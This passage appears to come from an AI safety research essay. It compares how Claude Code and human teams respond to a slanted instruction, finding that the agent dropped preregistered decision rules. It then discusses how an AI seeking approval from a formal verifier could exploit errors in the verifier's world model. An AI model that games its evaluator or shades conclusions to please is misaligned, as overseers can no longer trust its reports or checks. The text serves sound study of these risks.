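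Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The slanted instruction mainly changed how Claude Code reached a verdict. Under neutral instructions, it cited a decision rule written in advance in ten of its 20 reports, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the slanted instruction, it did so in only two. Without a fixed rule, the agent was in effect choosing its own evaluator. Human teams had some of this freedom too, and their estimates explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

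People also behave differently when their objective or their access to the evaluator changes. Kaggle entrants, who win prizes only for their scores on hidden test data, have mostly overfitted little, while companies on Chatbot Arena could test many variants privately and publish the best. In Briggs and colleagues' data, null results were more accepted in preregistered studies, although this is only a correlation.

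An agent's objective and access predict its behaviour better than the label "human" or "optimizer" does, but they don't determine it. Access limits which exploits are possible, and training and instructions affect whether the agent uses them. If an AI aims to deliver goods safely, human researchers are the better guide to the plans it will propose, though it may propose many more of them. Optimizers are the better guide if it aims to get plans approved, and its understanding of the task then makes it more dangerous.

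A verifier's designers have less control over the AI's access to the evaluator than the designers of a hidden test set. To prove that a plan is safe in a world model, the AI needs to know that model, including any errors in it. The designers could have the verifier construct the proofs, but that may be much harder than checking them. They could also check each plan against a second world model that the AI has never seen. The design by Dalrymple and colleagues allows for several world models. The second model would catch the route over the weak bridge only if its builders had not made the same mistake. It would stay hidden only if the AI learned little from each rejection.
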